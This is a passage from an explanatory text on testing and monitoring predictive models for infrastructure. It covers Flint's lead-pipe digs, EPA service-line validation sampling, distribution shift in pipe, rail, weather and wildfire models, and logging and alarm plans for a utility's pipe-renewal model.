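C = 5,000N + 3,000N(1/r − 1)

A contractor received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. At a hit rate of r, there are 1/r − 1 such unsuccessful digs for each line replaced. That is 0.25 digs at a hit rate of 80%, so each replacement costs an average of $5,750, including the unsuccessful digs. At 15%, it is about 5.7 digs, and the average rises to $22,000. A budget of $1 million would therefore replace about 174 lines at the higher hit rate and 45 at the lower.

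The formula assumes that crews start every job with a full excavation. The last column below estimates the cost if they first try the $250 vacuum truck, and dig in full at the quarter of homes where it fails:

| Hit rate | Homes visited per lead line | Cost per line, full digs only | Cost per line, truck first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | $5,300 | $5,400 |
| 80% | 1.25 | $5,750 | $5,500 |
| 50% | 2 | $8,000 | $6,250 |
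| 15% | 6.7 | $22,000 | $10,900 |

The truck would halve the cost without any model if the hit rate were 15%, but it would not be worth using if the rate were 90%. A city should therefore compare a model with cheaper inspection as well as with its old way of choosing homes.

### How strong the Flint evidence is

The modellers were judging their own work, and Abernethy and Schwartz later co-founded BlueConduit, a company that sells such predictions to other cities. But the city had to publish its excavation results under its settlement with NRDC, so outsiders can check the 15% figure.

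A bigger weakness is that nobody assigned homes or precincts to the two methods at random. The homes dug in 2016 and 2017 differed from those dug in 2018, and many of the early ones had been chosen because lead was likely. When the model returned in 2019, crews had still dug at almost no homes in the precincts with the highest predictions, so any sensible method that sent them there would have raised the hit rate.

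The city and the modellers may also have had different goals. According to NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, the 2017 settlement covered every home with an active water account. Suppose a city must dig at 10,000 homes, 4,000 of which have lead. At Flint's prices, the work would cost $38 million, or $9,500 per lead line, regardless of the order in which crews dig. A good model would still help crews remove lead sooner, which matters a great deal to a family with a small child. But it would reduce the total cost only if the city could stop early or replace some digs with predictions or cheaper inspections. The gap between $5,750 and $22,000 therefore overstates what a city would save if it had to check every home.

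The precinct figures are stronger evidence. The engineering firm ignored the model, so it dug in places with low predictions, where crews following the model would have had little reason to dig. These precincts had far less lead than those with high predictions, so the model's ranking was broadly right, but its probabilities were too high. In the five precincts where the firm dug most, they imply about 300 hazardous lines in 1,565 digs, and crews found about 130. The prediction for Precinct 48 was exactly right, but in the other four the model predicted about 190 and crews found about 20. One possible reason is that the model was trained on early digs in places rich in lead, which raised its predictions for precincts where it had little data.

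Such poor calibration matters most when a city is estimating its total bill or deciding which homes it can safely leave alone.

According to NRDC, Flint aimed in 2020 to finish the replacements that year but first needed residents' permission to inspect. The work took until 2025. That July, Michigan told the federal court that the replacements required by the settlement were complete and that crews had replaced nearly 11,000 lead pipes. In 2016 the modellers had estimated that the city needed 20,600 to 37,100 replacements. The figures cover different homes, because about a third of Flint's homes were unoccupied and the settlement excluded homes without an active account. Part of the gap may also come from the early digs at high-risk homes.

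### The US validation rule

US water systems will soon have to carry out random checks of their own. In October 2024 the EPA issued the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, which require water systems to identify the material of every service line and replace nearly all the lead ones, in most cases by the end of 2037. A lead line that a utility wrongly lists as safe would stay in the ground, so the rule requires the utility to validate its list, using a process described in an EPA fact sheet (2024).

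The utility starts with every line it lists as non-lead. It excludes lines that records show were installed after the federal lead ban took effect on 19 June 1988, or after an earlier state or local ban. It also excludes lines that someone has already visually inspected at two points, and lines that replaced old lead or galvanised ones. The rest form the validation pool, which would include any line that the utility classed as non-lead based only on a model's prediction.

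The utility then picks lines from the pool at random and inspects the outside of each pipe in at least two places, such as the meter pit and the point where the pipe enters the house. If the utility owns one part of the line and the resident owns the other, the utility must inspect both parts. The second check is needed because a line can be copper at one end and lead at the other, as hundreds were in Flint.

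A utility must inspect 20% of the lines in a pool of fewer than 1,500. The minimum is 322 lines for pools of 1,500 to 2,000 and rises in steps to 384 for pools of more than 50,000. Most utilities have until the end of 2034 to finish, but they have good reason to start sooner, because a family could spend years believing that its lead pipe is copper.

If the utility finds a lead line, it must report it to the state, correct the inventory and take any further steps the state requires. The fact sheet sets no number of errors at which an inventory fails, but it advises the utility to work out whether an error is isolated or points to a wider problem with its method. Even one error in a random sample deserves attention, because with 384 inspections in a pool of 60,000, each lead line found represents about 156 in the pool. Four would suggest about 625, with a 95% interval of roughly 170 to 1,600,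 so correcting only those four addresses would not fix the inventory.

### What 384 clean inspections prove

The number 384 comes from a standard formula for estimating a share, such as the share of voters who support a candidate:

n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Here n is the sample size, z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the true share and e is the margin of error. Nobody knows p in advance, so statisticians use 0.5, which gives the largest sample. With a margin of five percentage points, the result is

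n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 384

A smaller pool of N lines needs slightly fewer inspections, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) ÷ N). For 2,000 lines, the formula gives 322, the same as the rule's figure.

The formula answers the question "what share of the lines are lead, to within five points?" A utility that finds no lead in its sample has a different question: how much lead could there still be? If a share q of a large pool is lead, the chance that 384 random inspections all miss it is (1 − q)^384. Setting that chance to 5% gives

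q = 1 − 0.05^(1/384) = 0.0078

So if about 0.8% of the lines were lead, one sample in twenty would still find none. In a pool of 60,000, that is some 470 homes. A quick way to get the same answer is to divide three by the number of inspections. The table applies this test to pools of different sizes, allowing for the fact that inspections cover much of a small pool:

| Lines in the pool | Inspections required | Lead lines that could remain after a clean sample |
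|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12 (12%) |
| 1,000 | 200 | 13 (1.3%) |
| 2,000 | 322 | 16 (0.8%) |
| 10,000 | 371 | about 80 (0.8%) |
| 60,000 | 384 | about 470 (0.8%) |

Assurance about each home is weakest in the smallest systems, although the largest systems could leave the most families with lead pipes. A utility would need about 3,000 inspections to be equally sure that no more than 0.1% of a large pool of pipes was lead. At Flint's lowest price of $250 each, those inspections would cost $750,000, compared with $96,000 for 384.

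A citywide sample can also miss lead that is concentrated in one place. Suppose a pool of 60,000 lines includes an estate of 500 homes, half of them with lead, and there is no lead anywhere else. On average, about three of the 384 inspections would fall on the estate, and the whole sample would have a 20% chance of finding no lead. A utility that suspects an area should sample it separately. It can use a model to choose such areas, as long as it picks the homes within them at random.

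### Official encouragement for models

EPA's August 2026 guidance, *LCRI Service Line Inventories*, encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, to identify service lines. It also encourages the agencies that enforce the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements (LCRI), usually states, to allow these models. The enforcing agency must approve the method.

Some of the models EPA describes are very simple. In one, a utility inspects a random sample of the lines whose material it does not know and, if it finds no lead, classes all the rest as non-lead. The April draft, EPA's *Service Line Inventories* (2026), said that a utility could do this and did not mention approval at that step. The final version adds that the enforcing agency must agree. If the sample does contain lead, the utility may have to model parts of its network separately, such as areas that one builder developed at the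 same time.

Some regulators already accept this approach. EPA Region 8's *Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), which covers Wyoming and tribal lands in the region, calls for 95% confidence and a five-point margin. If neither the records nor the sample shows any lead, a utility there may assume "with a high level of confidence" that the remaining lines are non-lead, even if its records are poor. Oregon's *FAQ LCRR Inventory* also describes a random sample at 95% confidence. That confidence applies to the share of lead in the whole pool, and an individual home's pipe may not have been checked.

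If a utility tests its model with random inspections that are at least as strict as the rule's, and finishes them before November 2027, it can ask the state to let it skip the later validation and avoid paying for the same work twice. Before agreeing, the state should check that the developer did not also use the inspected homes to train the model.

Environmental groups objected to the guidance. Willson (2026) reports in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* that critics said it dwells on the obstacles utilities face and could delay replacements. In *Comment Letter*, written for the environmental policy group EPIC, Galante-Johnson supported predictive modelling but asked the EPA for more guidance on data quality and model reliability. The final text leaves the confidence level and margin of error to the enforcing agency and sets no minimum accuracy for a model. A state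 could fill this gap by requiring inspection of a random sample of the lines that a model classifies as safe, and by deciding in advance how many errors it will accept.

### Homes that nobody can inspect

Some residents refuse to let an inspector in or do not answer the door. If a utility cannot get access, the rule requires it to pick another line at random. This maintains the number of inspections, but the sample then represents only homes the utility can access.

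If a quarter of the homes in a pool of 60,000 refused inspection, a sample of 384 with no lead would support the 0.8% limit only for the other 45,000 homes, or at most about 350 lead lines. The 15,000 homes that refused could have a higher rate, for example if landlords of old houses refused more often than other owners. If 5% of those homes had lead, the utility would miss another 750 lines. Flint's vacuum-truck digs could have created a similar bias because they excluded homes with paved ground over the pipe.

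A utility should therefore report how many sampled homes it swapped for others and why. It can compare the ages and predicted risks of the homes it dropped with those of the homes it inspected. If the dropped homes are older or riskier, the utility should try again to inspect them before concluding that the pool has no lead lines. It can often inspect its own part of the line without entering the property. EPA Region 8 also accepts photographs from residents, together with the results of a simple scratch or magnet test.

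Access is also the central issue in a lawsuit over the rule. The American Water Works Association argues that the EPA cannot make utilities replace pipes on private property, because access to a pipe is not the same as control over it. The EPA replies that a public water system includes any service line that its operator can get access to for replacement. NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule Challenged by Water* (2026) describes community and environmental groups joining the EPA in defending the rule.

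A federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 30 September 2026. Kutzing and McProud, who work for an engineering consultancy, write in *Challenges to the LCRI* that the judges did not seem fully persuaded by either side. They expect a ruling around spring 2027. The rule remains in force in the meantime, and utilities must still submit their updated inventories by 1 November 2027.

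## How new places, new weather and changed networks defeat a tested model

A random sample of digs measures how well a model worked in one town in one year. The next town may have newer houses, and next winter may be colder than any in the record of pipe breaks. Such changes, called distribution shift, take several forms that need different remedies.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for what an agency records about an asset, such as its age and material, and y for the outcome, such as a break. P(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(y | x) is the chance of the outcome for an asset with inputs x. Statisticians can also start from the outcome, with P(y) for how common it is and P(x | y) for what the assets that had it look like:

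P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of an outcome given those inputs, P(y | x), does not. Suppose a water utility takes over a suburb where most mains are plastic. A plastic main of a given age in a given soil breaks as often there as in the city, but the model was trained on very few plastic mains.

In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Suppose a program sorts photographs of road sections into cracked and sound. After a hard winter, 20% of sections have cracks instead of 10%, but the cracks look the same. The odds of a crack have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so a photograph that used to have a 50% chance of showing a crack now has a 69% chance. An analyst who knows the new share of cracked sections can correct every prediction by multiplying the odds of a crack by this factor.

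In concept shift, P(y | x) changes in a way that no such formula can correct. Suppose a drought kills trees beside a power line. The company's records still show the same heights and distances from the wire, but dead branches fall on the line more often than live ones did.

A change in record-keeping can have the same effect. If crews start logging every damp joint as a break, P(y | x) rises although no pipe has got worse. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "supervision drift" for a change in the link between inputs and an indirect measure of the outcome. In the paper's genetics experiment, a model's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the target under the original conditions and 0.40 when the model had been trained on a different type of cell, but only 0.01 on readings taken five days later.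 The target was the late readings minus the early ones, which may explain part of the drop. Even so, a model that still works in a new place may not work at a later date.

### What new inputs can reveal

An agency usually has new inputs long before it has new outcomes. The utility gets the suburb's pipe register on the first day but may wait years for enough breaks to test the model. If the register shows 60% plastic mains, compared with 10% in the city, the utility can be sure that P(x), the distribution of inputs, has changed.

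A utility cannot tell from its register of mains whether P(y | x), the probability of a break given the recorded inputs, has stayed the same. Two suburbs could have identical registers, each listing 1,000 iron mains of the same ages in the same soils. In one suburb, 1% of the mains break each year. In the other, 3% break because pumps start and stop abruptly, which neither register records. Since the recorded inputs are identical, the utility can tell the suburbs apart only by counting breaks or inspecting pipes.

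Label shift is sometimes detectable without new outcomes. Suppose the road program flags 90% of cracked sections and 5% of sound ones. If it now flags a share F of all sections, the share q that is cracked satisfies

F = 0.90q + 0.05(1 − q)

If the program flags 22% of sections (F), then 20% are cracked (q), assuming its error rates have not changed. But if wet roads had raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, it would flag 22% of sections when only 10% were cracked.

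### Dutch trains from one month to the next

Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, measured how quickly a model can go out of date. They used about 84 million records of passenger trains' station stops between 2019 and 2024. For each stretch between two consecutive stops, the model predicted whether more than about 26% of a month's trains would arrive late, with cancelled trains counted as late. They trained it on data from one month and tested it on other data from that month or on data from later months.

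The scores below are for one of their tree-based models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of late stretches and the share of punctual stretches that the model correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Inputs | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Weather only | 0.638 | 0.499 |
| Network layout, traffic and operations | 0.692 | 0.599 |
| All of these | 0.702 | 0.563 |

Adding weather data improved the model slightly within a month but made it worse afterwards. As in the outage study, relying on the easier test would have led to choosing the wrong inputs.

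Covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, is one likely reason for the decline. Weather inputs changed significantly in 85% of comparisons between consecutive months, while no other group of inputs did so in more than 7%. A model trained only on January data has no examples of July temperatures. The share of stretches that counted as late also varied between 10% and 90% from month to month. But when Bao and colleagues redefined "late" to keep late and other stretches balanced in every month, the score of a version with all inputs still fell from 0.646 to 0.556, so this variation cannot be the whole explanation. They add that their tests of the inputs do not establish that P(y | x), the probability of lateness given the inputs, changed.

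A rule predicting that each stretch would perform as it did the previous month scored 0.808, far above any of the models. The comparison favours the rule because it used the previous month's delays and looked only one month ahead, while the models received no past delays and often had to predict much further ahead. Training on several years of data could also have let the models learn seasonal patterns. The result is therefore only weak evidence that machine learning cannot predict train delays.

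### Beyond the range of the records

Covariate shift is hardest to handle when new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. A decision tree sorts assets into groups with questions such as "is the main older than 85 years?" For each main, it predicts the average outcome of the training mains in the same group. If the oldest main in the training records is 90, no question about age can separate a 90-year-old main from a 130-year-old one, because no training main would be older than the cutoff.

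Suppose the yearly chance of a break rises steadily from 1% at age 60 to 2.5% at age 90, where the records stop:

| Age of main | Tree-based model | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 1% | 1% |
| 90 | about 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 110 | about 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 130 | about 2.5% | 4.5% |

Combining hundreds of decision trees does not help, because each tree's prediction stays constant beyond the range of the records, and so does their sum. A straight line is not necessarily better, because its predictions beyond that range also come from the form of the model rather than from evidence. The East Bay district's cast-iron mains, for example, seemed to become safer after about 70 years, so a line fitted to younger mains would have been badly wrong about older ones.

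The force of wind grows roughly with the square of its speed, so a gust of 100 miles per hour (mph) pushes on a power line about 2.8 times as hard as one of 60 mph. A tree-based model trained only on speeds up to 60 mph would treat the two gusts alike.

### Weather models and broken records

Weather forecasters currently disagree about whether machine learning must fail on events beyond past records. Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with a leading physics-based forecast on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew the further a record was exceeded. Dumé (2026), in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, reported that AI performs poorly on events without precedent in its training data.

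Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond the record* that the three models each give a single forecast and are rewarded in training for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. The best average forecast is 40°C, which is below the record. An analyst who looks only at days that reached 42°C will find this forecast two degrees too low every time, although nothing is wrong with it. An ensemble, a set of forecasts showing the range of possible outcomes, would give a one-in-three chance of a new record.

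Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, using weather over land in 2022. The AI ensembles forecast record heat and cold better, for almost every forecast length and margin by which the record was broken. Their advantage on record wind shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts longer.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI models had a similar advantage for record heat. Between 39% and 45% of the new records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction removed much of that gap by cutting the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%. But the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

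Both studies cover a single year. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, the models' ranking could reverse depending on which dataset they treated as the truth. Storms may also be harder to forecast than heat. 商傳媒's *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a university's test of a Google model on 385 tropical cyclones. The model beat the US government's hurricane models overall, but tended to underestimate peak strength and gave too narrow a range of outcomes.

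A temperature that breaks a local record may still be within the range of a weather model's training data, which covers decades of weather across the whole globe. A temperature that is new to London, for example, is ordinary in Madrid. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events by Learning from Other Regions*, an article from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, gives the same explanation. A utility that expects hotter summers could add break records from a hotter city, if pipes there respond to heat and soil in the same way. But five years of one utility's records, with about 1,000 breaks, contain far less variety than the world's weather, so the success of weather models is little reason to trust a pipe model outside the conditions in its own records.

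### California's wildfire models after Los Angeles

In January 2025 the Palisades and Eaton fires killed 31 people in Los Angeles County and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings. Two wet years had produced heavy growth of grass and shrubs, and then almost no rain fell after April 2024. Gusts reached 70 to 80 mph, with isolated gusts near 100 mph, and an index of fire danger set daily records. The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety then asked its advisers whether electricity companies' risk models adequately accounted for such conditions.

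The answer is in the Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a final staff draft dated May 2026. It covers the three largest companies: Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric. They calculate risk by multiplying the chance that their equipment starts a fire by the harm the fire would do, and the review deals only with the harm. Most of that calculation is not machine learning:

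| Part of the calculation | Method |
|---|---|
| Chance of an ignition | Machine learning |
| Weather and vegetation | Days that company experts choose from past records |
| Spread of the fire | Physical simulation |
| Harm | Estimates based on the simulated fires; PG&E also uses other evidence |

PG&E simulates fires on 571 of the worst weather days from 2003 to 2022, and San Diego Gas & Electric on 125 days from 2013 to 2021. Southern California Edison uses between 29 and 464 days from 1980 to 2021 in each of 13 zones. Using real days keeps the combinations of wind, heat and dryness realistic, but it excludes any combination that has not happened yet, and none of the three sets extends to January 2025.

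The physical equations in the simulations can fail outside the range of their data, much as a decision tree can. Researchers developed them from laboratory fires in winds below 12 mph, equivalent to about 30 mph in the open. In stronger winds, the simulated fires can become implausibly long and thin. The equations also leave out embers, which strong winds carry far ahead of a fire. Observers largely blamed embers for the destruction in Los Angeles. Modellers can add a separate program for embers, but it was designed for flat or regularly rolling ground.

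The board made no recommendations about the models companies use from hour to hour, such as when deciding whether to shut off power. Those models receive live weather data and experts can overrule them, whereas planning models get no such correction before the money is spent.

### What the board had already found

The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Recommendations to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety* (2025) criticised the way companies reported uncertainty. All six of California's investor-owned electricity companies used the same fire-spread model, supplied by Technosylva, so if it is wrong about some kind of fire, all six will make the same error.

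The board had not evaluated the model itself but cited a study in which the model's predictions of how fast fires spread were off by an average of 47%. The error ranged from 26% in shrubs to about 67% in timber. After the researchers adjusted one type of timber fuel for California's trees, the average error fell to 37%.

Companies reported some results to 15 significant digits, although a typical error of 37% makes even the second digit unreliable. A simulated speed of 2 mph, for example, could easily be 1.3 or 2.7 mph in reality. Companies also ran many simulations for each location and then reduced the results to one number, which hides whether the harm would be moderate in every fire or catastrophic in a few.

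The board also noted that strong winds can raise both the chance of an ignition and the harm from it, so averaging the two separately can badly understate the risk. Suppose a tenth of days are windy:

| | Chance of ignition | Harm from a fire | Expected harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $100 |
| Windy day | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $100,000 |

The true average is about $10,100 a day. Multiplying the average chance (0.019%) by the average harm ($10.9 million) gives only about $2,100.

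The board asked the state to make each company compare at least three spread models, including one that is open-source and peer-reviewed. It also asked for clear validation standards, ranges of results for a representative sample of circuits, and figures with no more digits than the evidence supports.

### Ranking circuits and valuing the work

The 2026 study distinguishes two uses of a risk score. A company can use the score to rank its circuits, or treat it as an absolute amount of harm and compare it with the cost of burying a line. If the model understated the harm by half everywhere, the ranking would not change. But a $3 million project that would prevent $4 million of harm would appear to prevent only $2 million, and the company would wrongly reject it.

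Extreme days can also change the ranking. California's utilities commission requires companies to use expected values, which are averages weighted by probability, when they compare costs and benefits. It allows them to report the worst outcomes as well. San Diego Gas & Electric told the board that adding more extreme scenarios would hardly change its expected values. That depends on how much worse the added days are. Here are two invented circuits, each with 100 simulated days:

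| | Harm on 99 days | Harm on the worst day | Average | Average after adding one more extreme day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | $10 million | $50 million | $10.4 million | $10.9 million |
| Circuit B | $2 million | $500 million | $7.0 million | $16.8 million |

Circuit A ranks first by the original average, but circuit B ranks first by the worst day. The last column adds a day with $60 million of harm on circuit A and $1 billion on circuit B, which puts B first by the average too. Nobody has shown whether California's real circuits follow this pattern. The board says it is unclear how extreme inputs affect the ranking, and a company could find out by rerunning its existing model.

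Some companies are relying less on simulated fires. PG&E told regulators that fire-spread models correlate poorly with the number of buildings destroyed, and it also considers whether a line is in a high-risk area and whether the day has dry winds. Southern California Edison is adding a statistical model of rare, catastrophic losses.

### The supplier's objections

Technosylva, the only organisation to comment on the draft, wrote that its model captures wind-driven fires particularly well, and cited a 2023 study and its evaluation of more than 5,000 fires. The board replied that the study counted any wind above 18.6 mph as high, far below the gusts in Los Angeles. But that category had no upper limit, so it may have included some very strong winds, which weakens the board's reply. Neither side gives the model's error on fires with gusts above, say, 60 mph, which would be more useful.

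Technosylva also said it would release a model in 2026 that estimates ember risk from wind speed, the dryness of dead vegetation and tree height. The board added this to its description. Such a statistical shortcut may well improve the estimates, but it too needs testing on winds as strong as those in Los Angeles.

Another objection was that the company's system is not deterministic, meaning it can give different outputs for the same input, because it runs many simulations of extreme days. The board answered that the system's core spread model is deterministic and that repeatedly sampling past weather cannot produce weather outside the record. The board is clearly right on this point, and Technosylva itself had said that its simulations currently focus on historical weather.

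Technosylva cited researchers who consider a 35% error in a fire's speed a reasonable standard. The board accepted that this standard might be adequate for emergency decisions made with experts present, but rejected it for planning. It argued that a planning model should be judged on the area a fire covers, since estimates of lost lives and buildings depend on that area. This is a sound objection to relying on speed alone, because two models can predict the same speed but have the fire heading towards different towns.

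The board made four recommendations to the state:

1. Carry out its 2025 recommendations on risk models in full.
2. Be cautious about basing decisions on absolute values of modelled risk.
3. Require companies to compare rankings based on expected values with rankings based on the highest or most extreme values.
4. Require companies to test and report on alternatives or additions to fire-spread models, including under realistic extreme conditions.

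The study shows that the models' inputs and equations do not cover conditions like those of January 2025. It does not measure how wrong the models would have been, because the board did not run them on the Los Angeles fires.

### Checks before a model goes into use

The easiest check is to compare each input in the old and new data. With 20,000 pipe segments, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter, so an analyst should look at the size of a difference as well as its significance. Comparing one input at a time can also miss new combinations. A city may have many iron mains and much clay soil but hardly any iron mains in clay, and a suburb with hundreds of iron mains in clay could still pass the check on each input.

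To find such combinations, an analyst can mix old and new records and train a separate classifier to predict which set each record came from. The further the classifier's area under the curve on held-out records rises above 0.5, the more the two sets differ. The analyst should leave out identifiers such as district codes, which would separate the sets perfectly but have nothing to do with breaks.

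The same classifier can help to estimate how well the model will perform in the new place. If s is the calibrated probability that a record is new, each old test record gets the weight

w = P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x) = s ÷ (1 − s) × (number of old records ÷ number of new records)

Suppose a road-condition model has an average error of 2 points on asphalt and 6 on concrete. Concrete makes up 10% of the 1,000 sections in its test but 50% of the roads in a new county. The average error in the test was 2.4 points, but reweighting the results to match the county's mix of roads raises the estimate to 4. This estimate is less certain because half the weight falls on only 100 concrete sections. The reweighted test carries about as much information as 360 equally weighted sections, calculated as (Σw)² ÷ Σw², where w is the weight of each section. Reweighting also assumes that the relationship between the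 model's inputs and the actual road condition, P(y | x), is the same in both places, and it cannot help with types of road that the test didn't include.

A map can show where those gaps are. The analyst measures how far each segment's inputs are from those of the most similar training segment, and shades the segment grey if the distance is unusually large. Meyer and Pebesma's "area of applicability" is a map of this type. If 600 of the invented utility's 20,000 segments are grey, engineers can rank those 600 by other means and use the model for the rest.

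Two models with the same test score can also disagree about new data. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) reports this for models that estimate temperature from sensor readings. A utility can treat such disagreement as a warning. For example, if two equally good models agree on 90% of their choices in the city but only 40% in a new suburb, the choices in the suburb depend heavily on which model the utility happened to pick. Agreement would be less informative, since both models could share the same mistake.

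In a stress scenario, the analyst reruns the model with inputs describing conditions that have not occurred. Weather researchers can produce realistic ones. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and made small changes to its starting conditions until a weather model turned it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The simulated storm had a lower central pressure than Sandy, though they warn that their model is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. If a company that owns power lines fed such a storm into a tree-based damage model, it might find that the predictions stop rising at the strongest wind on record. It would then need an engineering calculation for stronger winds.

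### What a prediction interval assumes

A vendor may offer a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction is a common way to calculate that range from a model's errors on data it has not seen. Suppose an analyst tests a road-condition model on 99 held-out roads, sorts the errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 6 points on a 100-point scale. The range for a new road is the prediction plus or minus 6 points, and it will contain the true condition at least 90% of the time.

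This guarantee holds for any type of model, but only if the new road is exchangeable with the 99. In other words, there must be no reason to expect a larger error on the new road than on the others. Roads in a colder county, or roads where truck traffic has changed, may not meet this condition. Reweighting can correct the interval after covariate shift if the weights are accurate, but it cannot correct for an unknown change in P(y | x).

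The 90% coverage is also an average over all roads. If nine roads in ten are asphalt, the intervals might cover 95% of asphalt roads and only 45% of concrete ones. When a whole network has the same bad winter, most of its intervals can fail in the same year. To estimate a range for next year's total breaks, a utility has to treat each past year as one observation, so twenty years of records give it only twenty observations.

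### Testing against futures unlike the past

Dominitz and Manski (2024) argue in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* that ordinary held-out tests cannot deal with this problem. Such a test measures how one trained model performs on one set of records, but not how the model would have turned out with a different training sample or how it will perform if the future population differs from the past one. They also point out that outcomes at some values of x provide no information about P(y | x) at another value unless the analyst adds an assumption linking them. For example, breaks on 90-year-old mains are evidence about 110-year-old mains only if the analyst assumes a limit on how fast the break rate can change with age. If it can change by at most one percentage point per decade, a rate of 2.5% at 90 years implies a rate between 0.5% and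 4.5% at 110.

Their alternative is to list every state of the world that the decision-maker considers possible and evaluate each choice in all of them. The regret of a choice c in state s is the extra loss it causes compared with the best choice in that state:

regret(c, s) = L(c, s) − min L(d, s), taking the minimum over all choices d

Dominitz and Manski favour the choice with the smallest maximum regret. Suppose the invented utility has mild winters in all its test years but fears a severe one. It could renew the 400 segments on the model's list, 400 shallow iron mains that its engineers consider vulnerable to frost, or half of each:

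| Renewal plan | Breaks caught, mild winter | Breaks caught, severe winter | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's list | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Engineers' list | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Half of each | 23 | 36 | 14 |

A held-out test covers only the mild column and favours the model. The half-and-half plan has the smallest maximum regret, falling at most 14 breaks short of the best plan.

Maximum regret ignores how likely each state is, which is a serious weakness. If a severe winter comes once in ten years, the model's list would catch 29 breaks a year on average and the mixed plan about 24. Dominitz and Manski also describe this kind of averaging, which suits a decision-maker with credible probabilities. The plan chosen under maximum regret also depends on which states are included, so an engineer can change it by adding an extremely unlikely disaster. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the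 full calculation is often too demanding and that analysts may have to compare a few simple options instead. A utility could manage a table like this one, which at least lets others see and dispute its assumptions.

*Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report from the Australian defence department's research agency, points out that cross-validation assumes a stable system. Its main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from internet searches. The estimates matched official figures in 2007 but got the timing and size of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012. Nobody is sure why, though Google had kept changing its search engine and people may have changed how they searched. Keevers recommends treating cross-validation as a first assessment, using a model only in conditions for which it has been validated, monitoring it afterwards and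 inviting criticism from people outside the project.

Held-out tests are still worth running despite both arguments, because they expose models that fail even when the future resembles the past. An analyst can also make the tests harder. The utility could train the model on every winter except the coldest and test it on the coldest, or train it on mains under 80 years old and test it on older ones. A model that fails such a test shouldn't be trusted in an even colder winter or on even older mains. Passing shows that the model can predict somewhat beyond its training data, but future conditions may differ from that data more than the test conditions did.

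Detecting concept shift still requires new outcome data. Before the utility uses its model in the suburb, it could inspect a random sample of mains there for corrosion and compare the results with the city's records for similar mains. Suppose inspectors find serious corrosion in 12 of 100 mains where the city's records suggest 4. Fewer than one in a thousand such samples would have 12 or more by chance alone, so the utility should rank the suburb's pipes by another method until it has enough local data to retrain the model.

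## Monitoring a model that is steering money

The hypothetical utility has tested its model and now uses it every December to choose 400 segments. Its pipes, weather and record-keeping will keep changing, so it needs a way to notice when the model stops working.

### What to log and who receives an alarm

Each December, staff should save a record for all 20,000 segments, including those they do not renew. The record should contain the inputs as they were that day (including any gaps), the model version, the segment's score and rank, and its rank under the two baseline rules. During the year, staff should add each change an engineer makes to the list, each repair or renewal, and each inspection with the reason for it. If they save only the scores, nobody can later tell whether an error in a main's score came from the model or from a wrong installation date.

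The rest of the plan might look like this:

| When evidence arrives | What staff check | Who receives an alarm | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the December deadline | Missing values, impossible dates, new material codes | Records manager | Correct the data, or have engineers rank the affected segments by hand |
| Before the December deadline | Inputs and scores, compared with those in the training data | Model analyst | Find the cause and report whether it changes the list |
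| Each month | Breaks by material and district, compared with the forecast | Model analyst | Check the weather and the crews' reporting before changing the model |
| After a year | Breaks on unrenewed segments, compared with the model's scores and the baseline rules | Head of asset planning | Keep, recalibrate, retrain or withdraw the model, and give written reasons |
| After several years | Random inspections, and breaks on new pipes | Head of asset planning | Review the target and the estimated benefit of renewal |

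The December checks can show that the model is receiving unfamiliar data, but only the later checks can show that its predictions are wrong. By then, the utility may have spent $36 million based on a bad list.

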